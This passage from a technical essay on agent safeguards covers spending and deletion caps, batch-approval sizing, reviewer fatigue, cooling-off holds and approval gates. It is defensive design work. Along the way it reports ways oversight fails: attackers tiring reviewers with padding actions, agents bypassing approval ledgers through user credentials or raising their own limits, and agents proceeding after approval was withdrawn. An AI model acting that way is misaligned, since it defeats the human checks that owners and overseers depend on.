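Suppose κ is $100 and K is $2,000 a day. An attacker who tricks the agent into granting $99 refunds gets twenty of them, worth $1,980, before the agent has to stop. Without K, the attacker could continue until someone noticed.

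The period should roll forward continuously, as in this proposal. With a cap of 500 deletions per calendar week, an agent could delete 500 accounts late on Sunday and another 500 early on Monday. A rolling cap would allow 500 in total over those two days. If T is the detection time, a rolling cap limits the damage to

damage ≤ K × ⌈T/Δ⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 500 deletions a week and an error that goes unnoticed for ten days, the most an agent can delete is 1,000 accounts. Under a calendar cap, ten days can touch three different weeks, so it could delete 1,500.

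The program should add up the actions of all agents that belong to the same owner, including any agents that those agents start, because ten agents with separate limits of $25,000 a month could together spend $250,000. It should also keep a total for each target. If twenty teams may each delete 50 records, their agents could together delete 1,000 records from one database unless that database has its own cap. Both totals are needed, because with only a cap on each database, one team's agents could delete 50 records from each of thirty databases.

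Aldridge and Krawciw give another reason to watch the total across agents built on the same AI model. If the supplier updates the model, the behaviour of all the agents could change at once, so their errors would not be independent.

Overlapping rules can unintentionally weaken a cap. Under *AESP*, an agent can have several spending policies at once, and the system approves a payment if any one of them allows it. This lets a company set a different limit for each supplier. But if an everyday policy and a looser emergency policy cover the same payment, the payment only has to meet the looser one. A cap on the running total should therefore be a separate limit that no policy can override.

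Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can use up an allowance before a legitimate request arrives. A faulty agent can do the same with a shared total. If forty agents share one total, a single faulty agent can use it up and stop the other thirty-nine. Giving each agent a smaller limit within the shared total reduces this risk.

Even a good cap on the running total still allows slow theft. The attacker in the refund example could take $1,980 a day, or $59,400 in thirty days, without reaching the cap. Someone still has to review what agents do below their limits, for instance by checking why an agent uses 99% of its allowance every day.

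### Who should be able to raise a limit

Limits also stop legitimate work, and administrators may respond by switching them off. In *Azure AD Sync Delete Safeguards*, Todd (2016) describes having to remove about 3,500 accounts from a consulting client's synchronisation with Microsoft's cloud, when the limit was 500. The tool's first errors did not mention the limit, and Todd found the cause only after checking the event log and doing some research. He then disabled the limit to let the deletions through, and he reminds readers who do the same to turn it back on.

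This is likely to happen when error messages are unclear and the quickest fix removes the protection altogether, as in the consultant's account, although one account can't show how common it is. While the limit is off, the tool also carries out any mistaken deletions that are waiting. Microsoft now advises organisations that often have large deletions to raise the limit instead of disabling it, but the higher limit then applies to every later export, including those that contain mistakes.

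Approving the one large job and leaving the limit unchanged is safer. Microsoft's newer tool, Entra Cloud Sync, works roughly this way. According to Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention*, the tool stops when it reaches the threshold, and an administrator can inspect the waiting deletions and then allow them. If the administrator doesn't want them, they fix the cause and restart the synchronisation. With this design, Todd could have approved 3,500 deletions without changing the limit of 500. The *Provable Authority* example treats the $50,000 payment the same way.

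GitHub's specification makes raising the limit easier than approving an exception. When a workflow exceeds its cap, the error message lists the rejected operations and shows the setting that would allow them next time. This is convenient for developers, but an agent that can change the workflow's settings could use the same information to raise its own limit. GitHub also has an optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow, and by default it exempts everyone with write access to the project. An agent working through a developer's account would probably be exempt too.

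No agent should be able to raise its own limit. *AESP* requires human authorisation, in some cases with a fingerprint or similar check, for any change that broadens what an agent may do. This stops an agent from raising its limit, but a hurried administrator still could. For example, Microsoft requires a senior administrator's credentials to disable the deletion limit in Entra Connect, but the person who wants the deletions may well have those credentials.

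Aldridge and Krawciw would have someone outside the team that owns the agent set and review both ceilings. They argue that the ceilings reflect how much risk the institution will accept, so the people who answer for the agent's performance should not decide them alone. A good choice for a batch limit is the owner of the target, such as the person responsible for the customer database, who would have to deal with the loss. Anyone should be able to lower the limit, since a limit that is too low only delays work. Only the owner of the target should be able to raise it, preferably for a fixed period so that it returns to its old value even if everyone forgets to lower it.

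Independent approval is also slower, which encourages people to bypass it, for example with a personal credential whose use no program counts. The owner of the target therefore needs a deputy who can approve a large list the same day. If such requests arrive every week, the limit is probably too low for the work, and the owner should raise it openly instead of repeatedly granting the same exception.

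## How many changes should one approval cover?

A large batch lets an error run longer before anyone looks, while small batches require more approvals, which take up reviewers' time. With rough estimates of the harm from late detection and the burden of review, a short calculation gives the batch size that minimizes their total.

### The best size if reviews always work

Suppose an agent makes its changes in batches of n, and a reviewer checks the results of each batch before approving the next. Each review costs a. Each change has a small chance q of starting an error that persists, as when a script slips by one row and every later change goes to the wrong customer. Each wrong change costs L. Assume for now that the reviewer always notices such errors.

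Reviews cost a/n per change. An error starts somewhere in a given batch with probability of about qn. It is equally likely to start anywhere in the batch, so on average about n/2 changes go wrong. The expected loss is qn × (n/2) × L per batch, or qnL/2 per change, which gives

cost per change = a/n + qnL/2

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at

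n* = √(2a/(qL))

Suppose a is $2, the cost of two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that q is 1 in 10,000 and L, the cost of each wrong change, is $10. The best batch size is then about 63 changes, and the cost is about 6 cents per change. If L is $1,000 instead, the best batch size is about 6.

A rough estimate of q is good enough. If the true q is four times the estimate, the chosen batch is twice the ideal size, and the cost per change is only 25% above the minimum. A bigger limitation is that the formula minimises the average cost, not the worst case. With L at $1,000, a batch of 6 puts about $6,000 at risk. A company that can't afford to lose that much at once needs a smaller batch than the formula gives.

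The same square root appears in a much older problem. A computer running a long job saves its state from time to time, so that a crash doesn't send it back to the beginning. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval between saves is about

T_c = √(2 × T_s × T_f)

where T_s is the time one save takes and T_f is the average time between failures. At a computer centre Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The cost of a review corresponds to the time for a save, and qL corresponds to the failure rate. But Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens, whereas an agent's error can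 continue until a reviewer recognises it.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model for agents that work through long tasks, such as filling a shopping cart. An error caught late takes longer to fix because the user has to trace the steps back to the first error and the agent has to redo everything after it. Each step can have its own chance of failure, so the model places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The model assumes that a check always reveals any existing error, but in the paper's pilot study, people failed to identify one in 5 of 40 trials.

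### Reviews that miss errors

Now suppose that each review catches a running error with probability r. The batch in which the error starts has n/2 wrong changes on average, as before. It takes 1/r reviews on average to catch the error, and each failed review lets another n changes go wrong. The average number of wrong changes is n/2 + n(1/r − 1), which simplifies to n(1/r − 1/2). The formulas become

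cost per change = a/n + qnL(1/r − 1/2)

n* = √(a/(qL(1/r − 1/2)))

With r = 0.136 and L = $10, the best batch size falls from 63 to about 17, and the cost per change rises from 6 cents to 23 cents. About one in twenty errors would survive twenty reviews, by which time the agent would have made more than 300 wrong changes. When reviews are weak, a batch limit also needs a cap on the running total of changes.

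The value 0.136 comes from the experiment in which Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command partway through a coding session. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked it in 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

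Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people may look harder at commands that affect their own projects. The decline may also partly reflect which testers saw the command late, since those who click quickly get through more prompts.

Reviewers did much better in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed twelve requests, half of them unsafe. They blocked 45% of the unsafe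 requests with a conventional prompt and 75.8% with the most informative one.

The table shows the best batch size at each of these rates, with a = $2, q = 1 in 10,000 and L = $10.

| Type of review | Bad requests blocked | Best batch size | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 100% | 63 | $0.06 |
| Most informative prompt, half of requests unsafe | 75.8% | 49 | $0.08 |
| Approval of each action in a simulated day | 59.6% | 41 | $0.10 |
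| Conventional prompt, half of requests unsafe | 45% | 34 | $0.12 |
| One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% | 17 | $0.23 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 10 | $0.39 |

Bad requests were common in the two smaller studies, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. People probably look harder when they keep finding problems. If an error starts only once in 10,000 changes, a reviewer will hardly ever see one, so the lower figures are probably closer to routine work, although none of the studies tested reviews of whole batches.

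### Rejection rates and detection rates

Anthropic reports that in real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents. These rejection rates are shares of all requests, so they don't measure the detection rate r, which is the share of bad requests that people reject.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and two are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses only those two rejects 0.2% of requests. A careless one who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves both dangerous ones rejects 3%. Most commands are probably fine, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that people click without reading. Only an experiment with planted commands can measure how often reviewers catch dangerous ones.

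The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, which is a reason to ask for approval of plans. It doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans, because they may reject a safe plan when they want a different design.

### When smaller batches backfire

When r falls, the formula recommends smaller batches, which means more prompts. If the extra prompts tire the reviewer, r falls again.

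When r is 0.136, a batch of 63 costs about $0.46 per change, and cutting the batch to 17 halves that to $0.23. But if the additional prompts lower r to 0.05, a batch of 17 costs $0.45 per change, which eliminates almost all of the savings.

Smaller batches can even make things worse. A job with 3,000 changes takes 48 approvals in batches of 63, so it ends before the reviewer has seen fifty prompts. In batches of 17 it takes 177 approvals, 127 of them after the fiftieth. If the reviewer catches 17% of errors over 48 prompts but only 5% over 177, the smaller batches raise the cost per change from $0.37 to $0.45.

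Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then got steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% and the rest ran automatically. These results depend on the decline Turan assumed, so they show what fatigue could do but don't measure how much fatigue real reviewers have.

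An attacker could tire a reviewer on purpose. In the same simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when 88% of routine actions went to the reviewer, and never when only 26% did. Even at 26%, it began to get through once the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

People who get too many prompts may also switch them off, and then a batch limit of ten gives no protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts,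 and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

### Making each review better

A higher r reduces the harm from mistakes without adding prompts. One way to raise it is to show the reviewer a summary of the whole batch and anything unusual in it. In the earlier example, 9,000 of the 12,000 accounts on the agent's deletion list belonged to active customers. A reviewer scrolling through the names would probably see nothing wrong. A line above the list reading "9,000 of these accounts have no login date" would give them a good chance of finding the mistake.

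Hossain and colleagues tested prompts of this kind. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send a file that it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine. The researchers compared four prompts:

- A short description of the action led people to approve 55% of unsafe requests.
- Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%.
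- Adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%.
- Presenting the same facts with a statement of their combined effect, linked to the evidence, reduced it to 24.2%.

Most of the improvement came from the added information. The last step only reorganised that information, and its apparent benefit may be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% with the short description.

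The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the last prompt and 16.3 with the first, so the cost of a review, a, rises together with r. Much of that cost is the interruption. If a review with the first prompt costs $2 in all, another 17 seconds adds only $0.28. The cost per change then falls from about $0.12 to about $0.09, and the best batch size rises from 34 to 53, which means fewer interruptions. If a consisted only of reading time, it would double, and the cost per change would stay at about $0.12.

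The summary, like the count of changes, should come from a program outside the agent. Such a program also makes mistakes. The one Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who trusts the summary may overlook the rest.

Reviewers can also catch more errors by sampling, which means opening a few items in the batch and checking them properly. If three-quarters of the accounts on a list are wrong, as in the example, a random sample of three will include at least one wrong account 98% of the time. An error that starts partway through a batch and persists is even easier to find, because the reviewer only needs to check the last change, provided they can tell that it is wrong.

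Sampling works badly for rare, scattered errors. If 1% of the changes are wrong, a sample of ten has less than a 10% chance of including a wrong one, and a reviewer would have to check about 300 changes to be 95% sure of finding one. The sample also has to come from the list that the agent will use, which Atlassian's trial batch did not.

### Dividing the work with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and each check costs very little. If a check costs one cent and catches 89% of errors, the formula gives a batch size of four and a cost of half a cent per change.

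That is too optimistic, because the formula assumes each review has an independent chance of catching the error. A classifier that misses an error once will probably miss it again in the next batch. A person can also miss the same kind of error repeatedly, but the problem is worse for a program that applies the same test each time.

Suppose instead that the classifier never catches the remaining 11% of errors, and that a person reviews larger batches to find them. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, about 5%, the best batch size is 31 changes, and the human reviews plus the errors that the classifier misses cost about $0.13 per change. If better prompts let the person catch half of these errors, the best batch size rises to 110 and the cost falls to about $0.04 per change. The classifier's own checks add less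 than a cent per change in either case. A person is therefore most useful reviewing a few large batches carefully.

Microsoft has argued for a similar division, in which people see only uncertain or high-impact actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But Yan's study suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions. In one group, an automated reviewer allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and a two-minute session is too short to test fatigue.

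Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Batch limits could help, because an approval that names the action, the items and their number leaves less room for this mistake.

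Claude Code also hands control back to a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This brings someone in when something seems to be going wrong, instead of after a fixed number of changes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations rotate reviewers between tasks, split long jobs into shifts, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. A company could apply the experimental result directly by switching reviewers well before the fiftieth prompt.

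### What one approval covers in current products

In current agents, one approval usually covers a type of action, a plan or a session. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compared 21 products and several research systems in April 2026. The table groups some of them by what one approval covers.

| What one approval covers | Products | Research systems | Changes it can authorise |
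|---|---|---|---|
| One command | Claude Code in manual mode, Cursor, Windsurf, Manus | None listed | Any number, if the command uses a wildcard or runs a script |
| One use of a tool | ChatGPT Actions, LangChain | None listed | Whatever the tool does in one call |
| A group of related actions | None listed | IsolateGPT | Everything in the group |
| A plan | Devin | ACE | Every step of the plan |
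| A session or all future uses | Copilot CLI, "always allow" in Claude Code | None listed | Any number of the permitted kind |
| An action that crosses a risk boundary | Codex | RTBAS | That action, while others run without asking |

None of these is a batch limit, and a user who approves a whole session does so before the agent has done anything the user could check.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can act inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) without approval but needs approval to act outside it. According to the survey, Anthropic found that a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. People then make fewer and more important decisions, but only if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. RTBAS, which requires approval only for actions it classifies as risky, blocked every targeted attack in its tests and completed 2% less of the legitimate work.

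Permission settings don't always work as their names suggest. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke permission to delete files in a folder. New sessions started without that permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

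A broad approval can also outlast the reason for it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If a tool offers "always allow" after the tenth identical prompt, the user may already have stopped reading the prompts.

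Asking people to write general rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's study. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that the agent asked about, more than either of the other groups.

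Devin's arrangement is closest to the one the calculation supports. The user approves the plan and reviews the proposed code changes at the end, and so checks both the intention and the result. For a job with thousands of changes, the plan should also state how many items of each kind the agent will change, and the system should pause after each batch so someone can check the results.

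## How does a cooling-off period work?

A cooling-off period is a wait before the commit point, the moment an action becomes irrevocable. According to Khan (2026) in *Stop Means Stop*, an email reaches that point when the system hands it over for delivery, and a payment when the system makes the request that captures the money. Until then, the system can still discard the draft or the prepared payment.

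### Where the delay goes

A delay can come before an action has any effect, as when a bank queues a payment until the next morning. Gmail's "undo send" delays each new message because Gmail can't recall a message after sending it, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. The delay is five seconds by default and thirty at most, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

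An action can also take effect at once but become permanent only after a delay. When a customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, deletes an encryption key, the key stops working immediately, but AWS erases it only after 7 to 30 days. AWS requires the wait because data encrypted with the key normally becomes unreadable for good once the key is gone. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes a similar wait, and Railway and Atlassian also delay permanent deletion.

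A large change can be made in stages, with a delay between them. The wait timer described in GitHub's *deployments and environments* can delay a job for up to 30 days. A team could release a new version of its software to a few servers and use the timer to wait a day before updating the rest.

| Action | Length of the wait | Effect during the wait | When the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in Gmail | 5 seconds by default, up to 30 | None | Gmail sends the email |
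| Deleting an encryption key at AWS | 30 days by default, 7 at least | The key can't be used | AWS erases the key |
| Destroying a key version at Google Cloud | 30 days by default, normally from 24 hours to 120 days | The key version can't be used | Google Cloud destroys it |
| Running a job behind GitHub's wait timer | 1 minute to 30 days | None | The job goes ahead |

Looking up the end of a wait is safer than calculating it. AWS may wait up to 24 hours longer than the customer asked for. Google Cloud's default is 30 days, but comments in its sample code still list 24 hours as the time customers have to restore a key. An agent that relied on those comments would give its user the wrong deadline.

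Delaying only the irreversible part of a job wastes the least time. Suppose an agent reads forty invoices, matches them to orders, prepares the payments and sends them, and the company wants a one-day wait. Waiting before each of the four steps adds four days. Waiting once at the start adds one day, but there is nothing to check yet, and the agent can still make a mistake afterwards. Waiting just before the payments go out also adds one day, and the reviewer can check the recipients and amounts.

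A soft delete can have even less of a downside. If a company closes 3,000 old accounts so that nobody can log in with a stolen password, it has that protection from the first day. Keeping the accounts until they are erased only uses some storage.

To apply this rule, someone has to decide which steps are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by what the person or agent who acted could restore or compensate for. Its default gate requires approval only for the three classes hardest to recover from. The class depends on the setup as well as the action, since an edit to a file is recoverable only if someone kept a copy. Restoring that copy can also erase a colleague's later work, so an edit gets harder to undo as people keep working on the file. For a message, the wait has to come before it is sent, because people who have read it will still know what it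 said after it is deleted.

### What a hold needs

The record of a hold, like the count for a batch limit, must be stored where the agent can't edit it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose an approval ledger that programs can add to but not change. A separate program holds the only credential for the final action and checks the ledger before using it. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the ledger.

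The length of the wait needs protection too. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, customers set the wait when they create a key and can't change it afterwards. An agent with a stolen administrator account therefore can't cut a 30-day wait to one day.

The store also has to survive a crash. If an action runs unless someone cancels it, the store should save each cancellation to disk before confirming it. Otherwise the system could make a cancelled payment after a restart.

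The notice of a hold should go to someone who would recognise an error. The owner of the data is usually a better choice than the person who gave the agent the job, who expects a deletion and may not know who else uses the data. AWS publishes a setup that sends an email whenever someone disables a key or schedules its deletion, but people may learn to ignore these emails because they also go out for correct deletions. The alarm in AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* is more informative, because it goes off only when a person or program tries to use the key during the wait.

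Cancelling an action should be easier than executing it, because a mistaken cancellation usually only causes a delay, while a mistaken deletion can destroy data. Google Cloud's documentation recommends the same administrator role for destroying and restoring keys, so an employee who spots a mistake may have to find an administrator first, unless the company has set up a custom role. One AWS template automatically cancels every scheduled key deletion, so a company that uses it needs a separate procedure for keys it does want to delete.

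A cancellation should also be final. In a system Khan built, a rejected action stays rejected even if a valid approval arrives later, so to try again, the agent has to make a new request with its own hold.

### When the time runs out

In Gmail, AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub's wait timer, a delayed action runs unless it is cancelled. The alternative is for the action to lapse unless it is confirmed. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a system for controlling and recording what agents do, which rejects a held action if the hold times out. Khan tested the same rule with a small program that rejected an action after half a second without a decision.

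The two rules give different results only when nobody responds in time. Let q be the chance that such an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, and D the cost if a correct action lapses and someone has to request it again. The expected cost is qL if the action runs and (1 − q)D if it lapses. Lapsing is therefore cheaper when

L > D(1 − q)/q

If one action in 1,000 is wrong and a lapse costs $20, letting actions run by default costs the same on average as letting them lapse when the loss from a wrong action, L, is about $20,000. A $500 payment should therefore run, while the deletion of a database worth $50,000 should lapse.

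This calculation leaves out the work of confirming actions. Under "lapses unless confirmed", someone has to confirm every correct action, which adds to reviewer fatigue. Under "runs unless cancelled", people only have to act when something is wrong, but they may fail to cancel a wrong action because the notice went to a spam folder.

An attacker can exploit that silence by making a request late on a Friday, when nobody will respond. For those requests q is much higher than average, which favours letting them lapse. But letting requests lapse is the wrong rule when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when a company needs to cancel a stolen password.

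### Making the effect visible

In the earlier example, customers noticed that their accounts had stopped working, so the soft delete exposed a mistake that a silent queue would have hidden. Program failures can expose mistakes in the same way. Google Cloud recommends disabling a key before scheduling its destruction, then watching the logs for programs that fail without it.

A cooling-off period can reveal errors that a careful reviewer would miss. For example, AWS keeps no record of how much data a key has encrypted, so someone reading a list of pending deletions can't look up what each one would destroy. Site suspensions like Atlassian's work because a site's users know they need it, even if nobody at the company does.

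A cooling-off period works only if someone tries to use the disabled item during the wait. If a program uses a key once every 90 days, a 30-day wait that starts at a random time has only a one-in-three chance of including a use. For a key used quarterly, Google Cloud advises keeping it disabled until the quarterly process has run successfully without it, so the wait ends after that run instead of on a fixed date.

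Some failures take longer to appear. Many AWS services encrypt data with separate data keys, which the main key protects. These services can keep working after someone schedules the main key for deletion, and fail only when they next need the main key. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half for encrypting and a private half for decrypting. Anyone who has downloaded the public half can keep encrypting data during and after the wait, and AWS's alarms can't detect this. Once AWS has erased the private half, nobody can decrypt that data.

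If an action takes visible effect during the cooling-off period, a mistake causes a real outage. Where even a short outage would be harmful, as in a hospital's records system, it may be better to hold the action in a queue, with no visible effect, and notify the owner.

### Actions that run during a hold

In 2026, Khan, an independent researcher, tested six frameworks that developers use to build agents, to see whether their approval pauses stop an agent. Five can pause for approval before an action, but all five let a parallel action run while another waited for approval. The sixth, CrewAI, collects feedback only after an action has run.

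The failure occurs when an agent starts several actions in the same step. For example, one branch may ask for approval while another sends a refund. The framework pauses the first branch but lets the second finish, so the refund has already gone out when the person clicks "reject". Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, one of the five frameworks. All 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that came in later steps or depended on the approval did.

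Khan then had four models work on three tasks that tend to produce parallel actions, again with LangGraph. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action leaked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The framework let the action through every time a model issued the parallel calls. The overall rate of 18% therefore measures how often these models issued such calls on tasks chosen to encourage them, and the rate may be quite different in ordinary use. On customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that Khan didn't create, the models mostly made their writes (actions that change something) one at a time. Claude always did, while GPT-4o sent several writes together in 9 of 52 batches.

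This habit depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent writes, such as releasing software and notifying people, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

Khan fixed this by adding a gate, a separate program outside the framework. Each tool has to submit its action to the gate and may act only when the gate releases it. With the gate, no action leaked in 1,200 runs. In a separate test on twenty customer service tasks, the gate released all twenty legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

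The gate also blocks anything submitted after the user cancels a run, because in several frameworks an action already in progress could still take effect after the cancellation. LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning after approval, which can repeat an action that came before the pause. The gate detects and blocks the repeat.

The gate controls only the tools routed through it, and a developer can forget to route one. Khan therefore also tested the gate with every other network connection blocked. A forgotten tool that acts over the network then fails with an error instead of acting unchecked.

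### Approvals that go stale

An action can complete its cooling-off period and still be wrong by the time it runs. Suppose a manager approves deleting 3,000 accounts that nobody has used for three years, with a seven-day hold. On the fourth day, the owner of one account logs in. The approval still covers that account, but the reason for deleting it no longer applies. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

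*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for such errors in 66 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 56, the agent relied on an earlier check of something that could have changed since. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between the check and the action was 1.7 seconds. Combining the two into a single operation cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

A 48-hour hold makes the gap about 100,000 times as long as 1.7 seconds. Combining the steps can't remove the gap because the wait is deliberate, so the program has to check the conditions again when the hold ends.

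Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In one case, OpenClaw would still run a script the user had approved after someone had rewritten its contents. In another, OpenClaw ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the rules. Santos-Grueiro also found that two agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, carry out approved actions without rereading the approval or checking for outside changes.

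Leaving the second check to the agent doesn't work well either. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or altered a fact it was based on, while the model was working. The instructions allowed the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often two of the models went ahead without authorisation.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
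|---|---|---|
| No signal about the change | 25 of 36 runs | 30 of 36 runs |
| A tool for looking up the current status | 2 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| A notice of the change | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 because GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. In some of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to learn that it no longer had approval.

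A timely notice helps, but the system that carries out the action should make the final check in the same indivisible operation as the action, so that nothing can change between the two. The check also has to confirm that a single approval is both still valid and for the current version. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still valid and approval 4 names the current version, so a program that checks the two conditions separately finds both met, although no valid approval covers version 8.

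Refusing an action whenever anything has changed is too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to put into use. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe. In the account example, the program should check again that nobody has logged in for three years. If it checked only for changes, an overnight job that reformatted every phone number would block all 3,000 deletions.

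Checking specific conditions has the opposite weakness, because it misses any condition that nobody thought to list. If, during the hold, a court ordered the company to keep some of the accounts, a program that checked only login dates would still erase them. When a deletion is large or involves valuable data, it may be worth refusing to proceed if anything has changed and having a person review it again.

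The rules can also change during the wait. Bindschaedler and colleagues check an action against the rules in force when its transaction began. That is reasonable for a review that takes minutes, but after a wait of several days the program should apply the current rules.

### What the agent should do during the wait

An agent can keep working during a hold. In *Right to History*, it can continue with any action that isn't subject to one. It can also read, plan and write drafts, since the system can discard this work if someone cancels the held action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes between what an agent has in its context, which a system can always roll back, and the agent's effects on the world, which it can only partly roll back.

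The agent may treat the held action as done. Suppose it requests a payment to a supplier, marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier to confirm. If someone then cancels the payment, the accounts are wrong and the supplier is expecting money that isn't coming. Khan's gate doesn't prevent such planning errors. It can hold the email separately, but a reviewer who sees only the email may approve it without knowing that the payment is still waiting.

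The program that manages the hold should therefore record which steps depend on the payment and release them only after the payment goes through. If the payment fails or someone cancels it, the email does not go out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a version of this in which the system compares the actual result with what the user approved, and later steps can treat the action as successful only if the two match.

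Waits can also add up when each step depends on the one before. Three such steps, each with its own 24-hour hold, take three days. If the agent can prepare all three in advance, submitting them together under a single hold is faster and lets the reviewer see how they fit together.

The reply to the agent should say that the action has not happened yet and when the wait ends. An agent that gets an unclear reply may try again, like the Railway customer who kept deleting the same volume. Each request therefore needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats it, such as "refund for order 4172". Khan's gate then matches the second request to the existing hold. If the agent made up a new identifier each time, the gate couldn't recognise the repeat, and a reviewer might approve the same refund twice.

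When a system refuses an action, agents may also look for another way to finish the job. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, three models found that they could no longer publish to production. In 11 of 12 runs they published to staging instead, which their instructions allowed. That was a good outcome, but an agent whose payment is on hold could try another account. So a hold, like a batch limit, has to cover every way of getting the same result.

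By the end of a long hold, such as seven days, the agent may have stopped running, or compaction may have removed the request from its context. The program that manages the hold should therefore carry out the action itself and tell the user the result. If someone cancels the action, the program should tell the user which later steps did not run, because the agent may no longer be there to clean up.

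## When is a delay worth its cost?

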